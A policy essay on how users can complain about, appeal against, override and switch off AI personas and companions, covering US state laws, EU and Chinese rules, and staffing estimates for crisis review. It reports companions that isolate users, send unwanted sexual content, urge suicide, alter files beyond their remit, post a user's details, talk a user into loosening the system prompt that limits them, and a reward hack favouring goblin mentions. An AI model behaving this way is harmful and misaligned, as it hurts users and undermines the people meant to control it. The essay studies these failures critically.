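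Some personas will be covered by a right of appeal. Suppose an employer uses Maya, a persona that interviews job applicants and scores them. Maya is sarcastic towards a candidate with a stammer, who then gives very short answers and gets a low score. The candidate can request a review of the rejection, but a reviewer who checks only whether the score fits the answers will uphold it. The reviewer has to read the interview itself to see that Maya's sarcasm helped to cause the short answers.

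California's rules start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business that uses software to make significant decisions without human involvement must, with some exceptions, offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. California exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado covers deployers of any size, including nonprofits. Neither state's list of covered decisions includes how a companion treats its user.

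Colorado also passed a Chatbot Safety Act in 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and have protocols for suicide and self-harm. On this description, the Act doesn't entitle users to a review. Colorado's other law will grant reviews, but it excludes most chatbots.

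Operators must also send the attorney general an annual report, which can include any extra metrics needed to judge whether their safeguards work. An easy first step would be to ask for the number of complaints, the time taken to answer them and the share upheld.

### Rules for posted content

The EU's Digital Services Act is built around material that users post, an approach that may suit personas better. Hosting services must let anyone report illegal content. Online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, must also let people challenge moderation decisions for at least six months, and software alone may not decide these challenges. People can then take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, which normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision does not bind the platform. Small companies are mostly exempt from these platform rules.

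Whether the act covers a persona seems to depend on which part of it someone complains about. A public gallery of user-made characters looks like an online platform, since the author supplies Wren's name and description and the company shows them to everyone. If Ruth reported the description as illegal and the company left it up, she could probably use both routes. Wren's messages to Dana seem less likely to be covered, because a model wrote them and only Dana received them. The description behind them may also be legal, since calling a character "fiercely loyal" breaks no law, however the model interprets the phrase. An assistant that has no public gallery and talks to one user at a time fits the definition of a platform even less well.

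The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is much faster but much narrower. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove an intimate image posted without the subject's consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The rule works because the person in the image can identify a particular file, and few people have a legitimate interest in keeping it online. Most persona complaints, however, concern a pattern of behaviour, and other users may value the character.

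The act also provides no procedure for the person who posted the image to contest its removal. If a 48-hour rule for personas had the same gap, people could easily get a character removed merely because they disliked it. A 48-hour limit would suit a persona that poses as a real person in sexual chats, since the victim can identify the persona by name. But 48 hours is too short to find out whether a character tends to isolate its users.

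Independent review of content disputes already exists. Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about posts on its social networks, and the EU's out-of-court bodies do similar work for several platforms. A board for personas would also need the power to make the company run swap tests on a character.

### What happens when companion users complain

In November 2025, Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 adult users of AI companions about their experience of harm and complaints. They recruited participants without payment through eight Reddit communities, with the moderators' permission. Participants had used companions for four months to five years. Some used dedicated apps such as Replika and Nomi.AI, and others general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

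The most pervasive realised harm was unsolicited sexual, violent or otherwise distressing material. One participant was using a Nomi.AI companion to work through emotions when its messages began to express a sexual fetish. Tricks from Reddit failed to stop it, and the participant deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Another had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning. Safety measures also caused distress. One participant said they "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling" when OpenAI's system rerouted a conversation, which brought a sudden change of tone and a blue badge.

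A few participants tried to report problems. The Nomi.AI user said the lead developer told people they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, and that the company deleted critical posts and blocked people who asked questions. A Replika user got "a wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested the user had probably tried to get round the safeguards. The participant whose conversation OpenAI had rerouted filed a disability complaint with the company and had heard nothing after more than a month.

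The researchers accepted these accounts as descriptions of lived experience and did not check them against company records. Some of the users may well have prompted the behaviour without realising it. Logs could settle whether they did, which is a good argument for keeping a proper record.

Participants wanted neither a ban on companions nor unregulated companies. They supported age limits in principle, but one objected to giving an outside firm names and birth dates, and another, who worked with teenagers, thought teenagers would get round any check. One participant accepted intervention over suicide or paedophilia but not guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Another doubted that companies were sincere, because a request the chatbot had refused could succeed on the fifth attempt. Eom and colleagues suggest that future rules might cover notice of major model changes,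 appeals against disruptive safety interventions and companies' responses to reports of harm.

Twenty volunteers can't show how often companies ignore complaints. The sample favours people who still like their companions and underrepresents those who gave up or suffered severe harm. Most participants were English-speaking and Western. Even so, the study shows why users should be able to complain privately, without having to raise the problem on a public forum or a Discord server. One participant received death and rape threats after posting a screenshot of a companion online.

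Large providers offer private channels for complaints. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can rate a reply, Character.AI lets users report a character, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accept appeals against account bans through online forms. The ban forms come closest to an appeal because users can ask the company to reverse a particular decision. A rating or report may alert staff to a problem, but it does not in itself entitle the user to an explanation by a set date.

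### A complaint from report to decision

Colorado has drafted a timetable that could be adapted to personas. The state's Department of Law published its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) in August 2026. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft would require the deployer to acknowledge a request within 10 days, complete the review within 45, suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime if possible, and use an independent reviewer where feasible. The law firm Seyfarth adds that the deployer must document the reviewer's qualifications, the evidence, the result and a written justification. The state revised the draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

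A similar procedure for Ruth's complaint about Wren might run as follows.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Ruth sends three screenshots. The platform gives her a case number and preserves the relevant chats and the current versions of Wren and the model. |
| Day 1 | A trained member of staff checks for immediate danger and finds none. |
| Day 3 | The platform invites Dana and Wren's author to respond. |
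| Day 10 | The reviewer confirms in writing what the complaint covers and what remedies are available. |
| Days 10 to 40 | The reviewer hears all three people and tests Wren. |
| Day 45 | The reviewer issues a decision with reasons. |
| Day 75 | Last day for any of the three to take the case to an outside body. |

If the check on day 1 had found danger, the case would have gone straight to a human moderator.

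Suppose Dana refuses to let the reviewer read her chats. Software can still confirm that the sentences in Ruth's screenshots appear in the logs, without showing staff anything else. The reviewer then runs a swap test with invented users who mention a worried relative. Wren, whose description includes the line "suspicious of anyone who upsets you", discourages contact with the relative in 18 of 50 conversations. A version without that line does so in only 2 of 50. If the line never stops Wren from discouraging contact, it accounts for about 16 of the 18 cases.

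The reviewer removes the line for everyone and leaves Wren in service. A blanket instruction never to advise distance from a relative would be simpler, but it would fail a user whose brother hits her. Dana receives the full findings and can decide whether to keep talking to Wren. Ruth learns that the platform confirmed and corrected a fault, but nothing about what Dana wrote. The author may propose new wording. Dana, Ruth and the author can each go to the outside body if they think the decision is wrong.

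One complaint was enough to justify this small test. A full review of Wren, which would cover all its behaviour and whether to remove it, should require either a grave allegation or a cluster of similar complaints. Popular characters attract more complaints, so it would be better to compare the number of complaints with the number expected for a character that popular than to set a fixed threshold.

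Suppose companions on the platform receive an average of two complaints of this kind per 10,000 users each month. Wren has 5,000 users, so the expected number is one. If complaints arrive independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and five or more would arrive by chance in about 0.4% of months. Five would therefore be a reasonable trigger. For a character with 500,000 users, the expected number is 100 and the equivalent trigger is nearly 130.

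Even so, a platform with 10,000 characters of Wren's size would get about 37 false alarms a month. That is acceptable if the trigger starts testing, but not if it automatically suspends the character. Some allegations, such as encouraging suicide or sexual talk with a child, should trigger a full review after a single credible report.

A trigger based on complaints can also miss harmful characters. Users tend to trust a flattering model more, as experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed, so a very flattering persona may attract few complaints. The platform should therefore also test some characters at random.

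### Volume, privacy and organised complaints

The cost of appeals depends heavily on how many people complain. If an assistant has 100 million weekly users and one in 100,000 of them complains each week, the company gets 1,000 complaints a week. If each reviewer completes three a day, five days a week, the company needs about 67 reviewers. If one user in 10,000 complains, it needs about 670. Grouping related complaints would reduce the number of reviewers needed, because 400 complaints about the same update may need only one investigation.

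Business groups have already objected to Colorado's version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged dates. Crenshaw also complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. This criticism is fair because it is hard to judge what is "commercially reasonable" without figures. The privacy group EPIC and two allies worry instead that the draft rules leave deployers ways to evade responsibility, and a standard as loose as "commercially reasonable" gives both sides grounds for concern.

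The August draft is meant to make the standard more precise. According to Seyfarth, deployers would weigh factors including the size and reversibility of the harm, the cost of a review, their own capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers. MultiState reports a presumption in favour of review when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. A similar presumption for personas could cover credible risks to life, harm to children and impersonation.

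The draft bars reviewers from using automated decision-making technology to help with the review, presumably so that they don't defer to another machine. This would suit personas badly, because someone investigating a persona needs software to search logs and run hundreds of test conversations. A better rule would let reviewers use AI to gather evidence, preferably a different model from the one under review, and require a person to make the decision and sign the reasons.

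Privacy is a more serious objection, because companion chats can contain a user's most intimate thoughts. Keeping every conversation for three years in case someone complains would create a large and tempting target for hackers. The platform can avoid much of this risk by deleting chats on its usual schedule unless someone complains, and keeping only old versions of the character and system prompt for years. These normally contain nothing about individual users. A user who complains late would have weaker evidence, but the reviewer could still test the old version of the persona.

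When the user complains, the reviewer should see only the relevant passages unless the user agrees to more. When someone else complains, the reviewer should normally need the user's permission to read anything. This rule needs an exception for serious danger, because otherwise an abuser who uses a persona to plan violence could block the investigation. A second member of staff should approve each use of the exception, and the platform should tell the user afterwards if it is safe.

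Suppose 5,000 people organise to send the same complaint about a companion designed for gay adults. If the outcome depends on tests, their campaign can force a review but cannot make the character behave worse during the tests. The platform can also count identical messages as one complaint and check quotations against its logs. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

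But companies should not dismiss complaints merely because they are organised. Users often learn from one another that a problem is not their fault, and a Reddit community may notice a harmful update before the company does. Ten complaints about the same fault, each in the user's own words and with a different transcript, are good evidence even if the users all met on the same forum.

### Appeals against a restriction or ban

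Users may also want to appeal an action the company has taken against them, such as closing their account, blocking a character they wrote or moving their conversations to a more cautious model. Existing rights fit these cases better because the company has made a definite decision about a person. In the EU, if an online platform suspends a user's account for breaking its rules, the user can complain through the platform's internal system and then go to an out-of-court body. Article 22 of the GDPR might also apply if software alone imposed the suspension and the effects were serious enough. Colorado's right to human review is unlikely to help because the law excludes content moderation.

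Restrictions that leave a user's account open are harder to contest. The participant whose chats OpenAI rerouted still had an account, but may not have known which message triggered the change. A short notice could explain what happened and offer a review. Another participant in the same study preferred Gemini's static disclaimers, which avoid some of this problem by adding a warning without changing the tone of the conversation.

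A ban can also cut users off from the evidence they need for an appeal. If a classifier mistakes a crime novel for a murder plan, the chats that would prove the mistake are inside the banned account. The company should give banned users a copy of the relevant conversations, or at least preserve them until the appeal ends. Companion users have a further reason to want a quick decision, since a ban separates them from a character they may be attached to.

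Colorado's idea of suspending the adverse outcome during the review needs an exception for cases where restoring access would put someone else at serious risk. Restoring the novelist's access while the reviewer reads the chats would do little harm, but restoring it for the alleged stalker whose ChatGPT account a California judge ordered to stay locked could have put his former girlfriend in danger. When the company keeps an account locked during an appeal, it should decide the appeal faster because the user has no access while waiting.

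Telling someone only "You broke our rules" gives them too little to contest, but a full explanation could reveal who complained. The novelist should learn which passages the classifier flagged and which rule those passages supposedly broke. Someone banned for threatening an ex-partner should learn which of their own messages led to the ban, but not whether the ex-partner reported them.

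## Human override: stepping into a conversation or changing behaviour

The platform took 45 days to decide Ruth's complaint about Wren, which is reasonable when the question is whether a character has a fault. It would be far too slow if Dana told Wren tonight that she wanted to die. That emergency would call for an override, as do smaller problems that someone could fix immediately, such as a companion that keeps sending messages after midnight.

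In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examine 22 AI agents and distinguish two ways for a person to regain control. Interruption pauses or stops the agent, while takeover puts a person in charge of the work. In a conversation, a platform could interrupt Wren by silencing it, or take over by having a counsellor type to Dana. A person can also change the persona's behaviour and let the conversation continue, for example by deleting a line from its description.

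Four kinds of people might override a persona. The user can change the persona or leave. A parent or trusted contact can step in on the user's behalf. The company's staff can pause a chat or take it over. Where an institution such as an employer deploys the persona, a member of its staff can act as an overseer and interrupt the system.

### Settings, instructions and the exit

Code enforces some of a companion's limits, while others are only instructions that the model might not follow. For their 2026 study of self-built companions, Feng and colleagues (a different team) read the code, prompts and documentation of 12 open-source projects, without running any of them. The main comparison covered four companions and four assistants. The other four projects were one that serves both purposes and three reusable components. The table gives one limit from each of six projects.

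| Project | Limit on the AI | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | Pauses contact after the user says goodbye | Code |
| Miru (companion) | Checks for recent user activity before delivering a message | Code |
| Sentient (assistant) | Holds notifications during quiet hours | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Makes similar suggestions less often after a refusal | Code, once the model has judged that the user refused |
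| GAIA (assistant) | Does not repeat offers the user has declined | An instruction to the model |
| dylan-heartbeat (companion add-on) | Stays silent if the model writes a special "no action" marker | The model's choice, since any other output goes to the user's phone |

The same unwanted message at 3 a.m. therefore has a different explanation in each project. In Sentient, the developer's checks did not cover the situation. In GAIA, the model has probably failed to follow its instructions. In dylan-heartbeat, the software may be working as its author intended.

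A user who answers one of Miru's messages with "leave me alone" may also think they have set a rule, when Miru has only added a note about how close the two of them are. Miru writes the user's responses to earlier messages into its records of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows those records to the user.

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described their companions as romantic partners. Several discovered a control's weakness only after something went wrong. One woman's companion altered files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection, and she then restricted it to read-only access. Another woman's companion disclosed her occupation in a forum post. She asked for the post to be deleted and revised, and the companion generally consulted her afterwards, but this seems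 to have depended on its cooperation. A third woman repeatedly corrected her companion for choosing the wrong tools, then lost patience and moved most of her conversations to a different model.

One participant's companion told her that her system prompt was too controlling, and she deleted much of it at his "strong suggestion". She kept the right to intervene when he made errors, and nothing suggests that the change harmed her. But her case shows that when overrides are left to users, a persona can influence the person who is supposed to control it.

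The researchers didn't verify these accounts, and commercial companions may work differently. Their customers are worse off in one respect, because they can't read the code to find out which limits are enforced. Feng and colleagues recommend that frameworks for building companions store refusals as rules instead of prompt instructions, offer read-only modes and confirmation for individual actions, and send a message only when the model has explicitly decided to. Commercial platforms could do the same, and could label each setting as enforced or advisory.

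Leaving is the only override that code can guarantee to every user. China's rules on human-like companions, in force since July 2026, require providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit by button, voice or keyword. Providers may not obstruct the exit by continuing to talk (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Perez notes that the US states of Georgia, Connecticut and Washington forbid operators to make statements designed to discourage a user from taking a break. These rules don't help Dana, who is free to leave Wren but doesn't want to.

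### Parents and trusted contacts

The Chinese rules require providers to let parents receive safety alerts, read summaries of a child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. They also ban virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors, so a parent should never have to block one. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve US state laws, ten of which add protections for minors, generally including parental controls.

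Software can reliably block a character or end a session after an hour, but safety alerts and chat summaries are less dependable. An alert depends on a classifier correctly judging when a child is in danger, and the model that summarises a child's chats may leave out the important part.

Parental controls can also go too far. The December 2025 draft of the Chinese rules let guardians have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* imagines a 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years, until a parent emails the platform and has the whole history erased. Latham & Watkins' list of parental powers in the final text doesn't include deletion. Leaving it out seems right, since blocking the character would protect the child just as well and could be reversed if the parent was wrong.

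For adults, the nearest equivalent is an emergency contact. Providers in China must collect the contact's details when a user registers, and must use them if the user's life is in danger. Suppose Dana had named Ruth. An alert would let Ruth telephone or drive over, which no moderator can do, but being the contact shouldn't also let her silence Wren. Some users may be in danger from their contact, such as a teenager who tells a chatbot that the father listed as their contact is violent. Platforms should let users choose the contact where possible, and a staff member should read the conversation before anyone calls the contact.

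### The overseer under the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal provision on overrides. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it possible for a human overseer to intervene in its operation or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider must also explain the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and the deployer assigns someone to use the override. Perez points out that no public authority has power over the button.

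Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Maya, the persona that interviews job applicants, would count because recruitment is a high-risk use, so a recruiter should be able to stop her mid-interview. Wren would not count, because the act doesn't automatically treat consumer companions as high-risk. The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses, though, and Geopolitechs argues that emotional dependence is the sort of vulnerability that could justify adding companions. The postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 would also delay article 14 for Maya.

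Even for Maya, it is unclear what a safe state would be. A factory robot is safe when it stops moving, but if Maya vanishes while an applicant is answering, the applicant may conclude that they have failed, and they could lose the job because of a score based on half an interview. A sensible safe state would save the transcript, cancel the score and tell the applicant that a person will continue. Perez found no instrument that specifies what a safe halt requires or what should follow it.

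Another weakness is that the article requires only that someone be able to intervene. A recruiter supervising 200 simultaneous interviews has a working override button but little chance of knowing when to press it. Deployers have a separate duty to suspend a high-risk system they have reason to think is dangerous, but that also depends on somebody noticing the danger.

### Crisis protocols in US states

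A company's staff can often step in without any duty to do so. In early 2025 the podcast host Al Nowatzki told Nomi AI that his AI girlfriend had told him to kill himself, and a representative replied that the company did not want to "censor" the bot. *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes the case in a list of chatbot-linked harms.

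US states have begun to impose duties on operators of AI companions, but these mostly concern what the software must do. All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require operators to have a protocol that detects expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to crisis services. Several also cover violence to others, eating disorders or severe emotional crises. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

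California's law, SB 243, is typical. The operator must maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and publish the details on its website. From July 2027 it must also report each year how many referrals it made. That count will not show whether anyone called the hotline or whether the persona changed its behaviour afterwards.

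Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further by requiring protocols to include escalation for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving the hotline details, the operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what "additional intervention" the AI then provides. This is better than repeating the hotline details, but as Tobey and colleagues describe it, the AI still provides the intervention, and an escalation procedure need not bring a person into the conversation.

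Perez checked thirteen statutes in twelve states and found that none gives operators the stronger duty of ending the interaction. Perez did not cover Colorado, Hawaii or Rhode Island. Tobey and colleagues mention no such duty in those three states, but their article is a summary and could have left one out. Neither work covers New York's newer act, from October 2026, so it is too early to say that no state has such a duty.

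### California's PAUSE Act

Of these proposals, AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, came closest to requiring human involvement. Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced the bill in February 2026. It relied on the term "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates, in context and not just by keywords, that the user intends or wants to harm themselves or someone else.

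After the first such statement, the chatbot would have warned the user, encouraged them to seek human support and displayed the details of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. If the operator's system detected a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have immediately stopped replying, except to show a fixed message that explained the pause and repeated the hotline details. The pause would have lasted until a human moderator, who would have had to be an employee or agent of the operator, had reviewed the statement in context, decided what to do and recorded the reasons. The operator could not have described the pause as a punishment or told the user how great a risk they posed.

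The moderator would have followed the operator's own published policy, which might provide for ending the pause, suspending the account or notifying contacts or the authorities. According to the committee's analysis, the bill did not require any particular outcome. An operator could therefore have complied with a policy of ending nearly every pause after a quick look.

GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) reproduces an earlier version alongside the amendments. In that version, the chatbot itself would start a 20-minute pause, with no human review. Users would have known when the conversation would resume but might never have reached a human. The April amendments added a human reviewer and removed the time limit, so users would be sure of a review but wouldn't know when it would happen.

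The California Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses many of the state's therapists. According to its *Bill Analysis* (2026), a board committee recommended supporting the bill, but staff asked Pellerin's office about three gaps. The bill required no training for moderators, included no reason for choosing 72 hours, and put no limit on how long a review could take.

The 72-hour rule also has a drawback that the board didn't raise. A person who states a clear intention once and then closes the app would get a hotline number but no human review. Waiting for a second statement filters out some one-off mistakes, such as a bad joke that the classifier wrongly flags, but it does much less to prevent repeated ones. A novelist writing about suicide, for example, will probably trigger the classifier every evening.

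The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, where a committee cancelled three hearings in June at Pellerin's request. Perez lists it as not enacted.

### Human takeover in China

China considered going further than a pause. Article 11 of its December 2025 draft, translated by Geopolitechs, would have required providers to have a human operator take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly. Article 22 would have required providers to assess their takeover measures as part of a regular security assessment.

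The final text of April 2026 no longer seems to require a human takeover. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, a provider that detects a threat to someone's life must "intervene" and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The corresponding item in the safety assessment now covers how the provider identifies extreme situations and carries out an emergency response. A provider could still bring a person into the chat, but it could presumably also rely on an automatic message and a telephone call.

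| | December 2025 draft | April 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | User explicitly proposes suicide, self-harm or another extreme act | Provider detects a life-threatening situation or risk of major property loss |
| Conversation | A human operator takes over | The provider intervenes, by unspecified means |
| Outside help | Guardian or emergency contact | Guardian or emergency contact |

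The final trigger looks broader, since it doesn't depend on an explicit proposal. A government might widen the trigger and loosen the response at the same time because a provider can send automatic messages to as many people as its classifier flags, whereas each takeover occupies a trained person for as long as the conversation lasts.

A takeover also raises a question of honesty that neither version appears to settle. If a counsellor starts typing in Wren's window, Dana may think she is still talking to Wren. The counsellor could keep her trust by writing as Wren, but Dana would then be confiding in a stranger without knowing it. The counsellor would do better to give a name and say that Wren has stopped.

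### How many reviewers a pause would need

Suppose a companion service has 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 0.15% are in crisis in a given week. Its classifier detects 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A moderator spends ten minutes on each person flagged.

Of 1,000,000 people, 1,500 are in crisis, and the classifier finds 1,350 of them. It also flags 9,985 people who are not in crisis, so only about 12% of the 11,335 flags are right. People in crisis are so rare that even a 1% error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than correct ones. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all takes about 1,889 hours a week, or about 47 people working 40 hours each.

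The prevalence is realistic. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. (The committee's analysis of AB 1988 cites a separate OpenAI estimate that roughly 560,000 weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania.) The rate could be higher on a companion service that attracts lonely people, and the PAUSE Act also covered threats to others. The detection and false alarm rates are only assumptions, and one of them matters far more than the prevalence.

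| Assumptions | People flagged per week | Flags that are right | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 11,335 | 12% | 47 |
| Twice as many people in crisis (0.3%) | 12,670 | 21% | 53 |
| A tenth as many false alarms (0.1%) | about 2,350 | 57% | 10 |

In this example, doubling the number of people in crisis adds six reviewers, while cutting false alarms by nine-tenths saves 37. To make human review affordable, an operator should therefore first reduce its classifier's false alarms, as long as the classifier doesn't then miss more people in real danger. The one in this example already misses 150 such people a week.

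Forty-seven reviewers would also be too few in practice, because flags arrive at random and the queue would keep growing unless the reviewers were never idle. About 67 people are flagged every hour and a reviewer can handle six, so at least 12 reviewers have to be on duty day and night. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait is about ten minutes with 12 reviewers and less than one minute with 15. Keeping 12 on duty every hour of the week takes about 50 full-time staff, and keeping 15 takes about 63, before allowing for holidays or busy times of day.

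The time limit that the Board of Behavioral Sciences asked about looks feasible. Cutting the wait from ten minutes to one requires about a quarter more staff. Staffing would be harder for the largest services, since one with 100 million weekly users would need about 4,700 reviewers on the original assumptions. The PAUSE Act would have needed fewer reviewers because it required review only after a second flag, but how many fewer depends on how often the same people are flagged twice.

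### Whether human overseers catch errors

All of this assumes that the moderator will make a better decision than the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Green also objected that such policies make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto the overseer. Green proposed instead that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

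Later experiments support part of this. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

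Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reached a more reassuring result the same year. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, they found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The two results are compatible, because people may give too much weight to advice in general without trusting algorithms more than human experts.

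A crisis moderator's work differs from a radiologist's because the moderator knows that the classifier has flagged the conversation, but also sees about seven false alarms for every real case. After reviewing a few hundred conversations with novelists and people quoting song lyrics, a moderator is more likely to dismiss someone who means it than to trust the classifier too much. Experiments on people who trust a machine too much are therefore of little help in understanding that mistake.

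Operators could measure how often moderators misjudge conversations by mixing ones with a known outcome, from consenting or invented users, into the queue and recording how often each moderator gets them right. If moderators missed a third of the genuine cases, the operator would know to change their training, their workload or how much of each conversation they see. An annual report like the one in the PAUSE Act, which was to cover crisis expressions, pauses and the action taken, would be much more informative if it included that figure.

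### When a pause leaves someone alone

Part of the case for a pause is the harm that can occur without one. The committee's list includes a 23-year-old Texan who died in July 2025 after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. According to the lawsuit, the chatbot encouraged him throughout and praised his suicide note. If so, silence after the second warning sign would have been better than the replies he received. The bill's findings also cite crisis counselling research in which interrupting rumination and introducing pauses reduced emotional intensity.

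But a counsellor who suggests a pause stays with the person, while a paused companion stops replying. Someone who has just told their closest confidant that they want to die might easily take the silence as rejection, however gently the fixed message is worded. The user who felt stigmatised when OpenAI rerouted a conversation was still getting replies. Under the amended PAUSE Act, a person in much greater distress could have waited hours with a telephone number they had already decided not to call. Most of the people flagged would not be in crisis, and would lose access to their companion for no benefit.

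Some of this is avoidable. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes overrides for automated traffic signals, heating and power grids, with two features the PAUSE Act lacked. Every override expires, after four hours if a duty engineer ordered it, 72 hours for a city official and 30 days for a civic board. The overridden system also switches to a simpler fallback that engineers have already tested, instead of stopping. In a simulation of traffic signals, the fallback cut pedestrians' median wait from 90 to 56 seconds and delayed vehicles by an average of six seconds. The data were synthetic and are not evidence about people in crisis, but the design carries over well to AI personas.

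For a companion, the fallback could be a plain assistant that keeps replying without the character's name, backstory or endearments, says that a person is on the way, and won't discuss methods of self-harm. A little evidence suggests this could work: in the replay by Lu and colleagues, holding the model near its assistant character removed the harm. The replay covered only one conversation with a simulated user, so a company should test the fallback with clinicians before relying on it. If no moderator arrives within, say, ten minutes, the fallback could continue while the platform brings in a crisis service.

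A plain assistant may also hold the user's attention better than silence does, and a user who gets no reply can open another app in seconds. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting and discovered after the attack that she had opened another. If a pause leads someone to switch to a chatbot with no crisis protocol, they could be worse off than if the conversation had continued.

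## Switching a persona off: what is removed and how often it happens

A pause protects one user while it lasts, but the persona keeps talking to everyone else. If the character itself is harmful, the company may have to change or withdraw it for all users. People use "switching off" to mean several different acts, most of which leave some part of the persona with the company or someone else.

### Six steps from an edit to deletion

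The table lists the main steps roughly in order of how hard they are to undo. The first two leave a version of the persona in service, so they are not strictly decommissioning.

| Step | What the company removes | What can survive | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Some of the instructions | The trained character, memories, saved copies of the old prompt | Yes, within minutes |
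| Roll back an update | The latest version of the model or software | The withdrawn version in storage, memories formed while it ran | Yes, if it kept the newer version |
| Withdraw one character | The name, the description and access to them | Other people's copies of the description, exported chats, traits trained into the model | Yes, if it kept the description and memories |
| Suspend the service | Access, through one channel or all of them | The whole persona, plus other deployers' products on the same model | Yes, by restoring access |
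| Retire the model | The company's own offer of the model | Stored weights, downloaded copies, models derived from it | Yes, while it has the weights |
| Delete the weights | The company's copies of the model | Copies elsewhere, derived models, later models trained on its output | No, unless a copy turns up |

A mild step can still affect many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one edit to its system prompt reached far more people than removing Wren, which has 5,000 users, would. An edit can also take away what users valued most, as Replika's customers found in 2023 when the company restricted erotic role-play.

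If the platform withdrew Wren, the author could paste the description into a rival service the same evening. The copy would probably run on a different model and would have no information about Dana unless she had exported her chats, so it might behave differently. But it would still contain the line "suspicious of anyone who upsets you". A companion that someone has built on their own computer is even harder to remove, because no platform hosts the character and only the developer of the underlying model can cut it off.

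Even that is impossible with open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download. The developer can take down the official download page, but existing copies will still run and their owners can retrain them. Retirement and deletion are therefore strong measures only when the weights have stayed inside the company. Even then, Perez points out, an outsider can't easily confirm a deletion, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise.

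A company that retires a model, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, can keep the weights and bring the model back. Deleting the weights removes that option and destroys evidence, because a reviewer who wants to rerun Wren's conversations needs the model that Wren ran on. It would be sensible to delete weights only after every complaint about the personas built on them is closed.

### What a withdrawn character leaves in the model

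Wren is a description added on top of someone else's model, so removing it should leave the model as it was. The same may not be true of a character that the developer has trained into the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented example, which is a comic one.

ChatGPT used to offer a selectable personality called Nerdy. During training, OpenAI encouraged its playful style with a reward that turned out to favour answers mentioning goblins or gremlins. The reward scored these answers higher than other answers to the same problems in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses.

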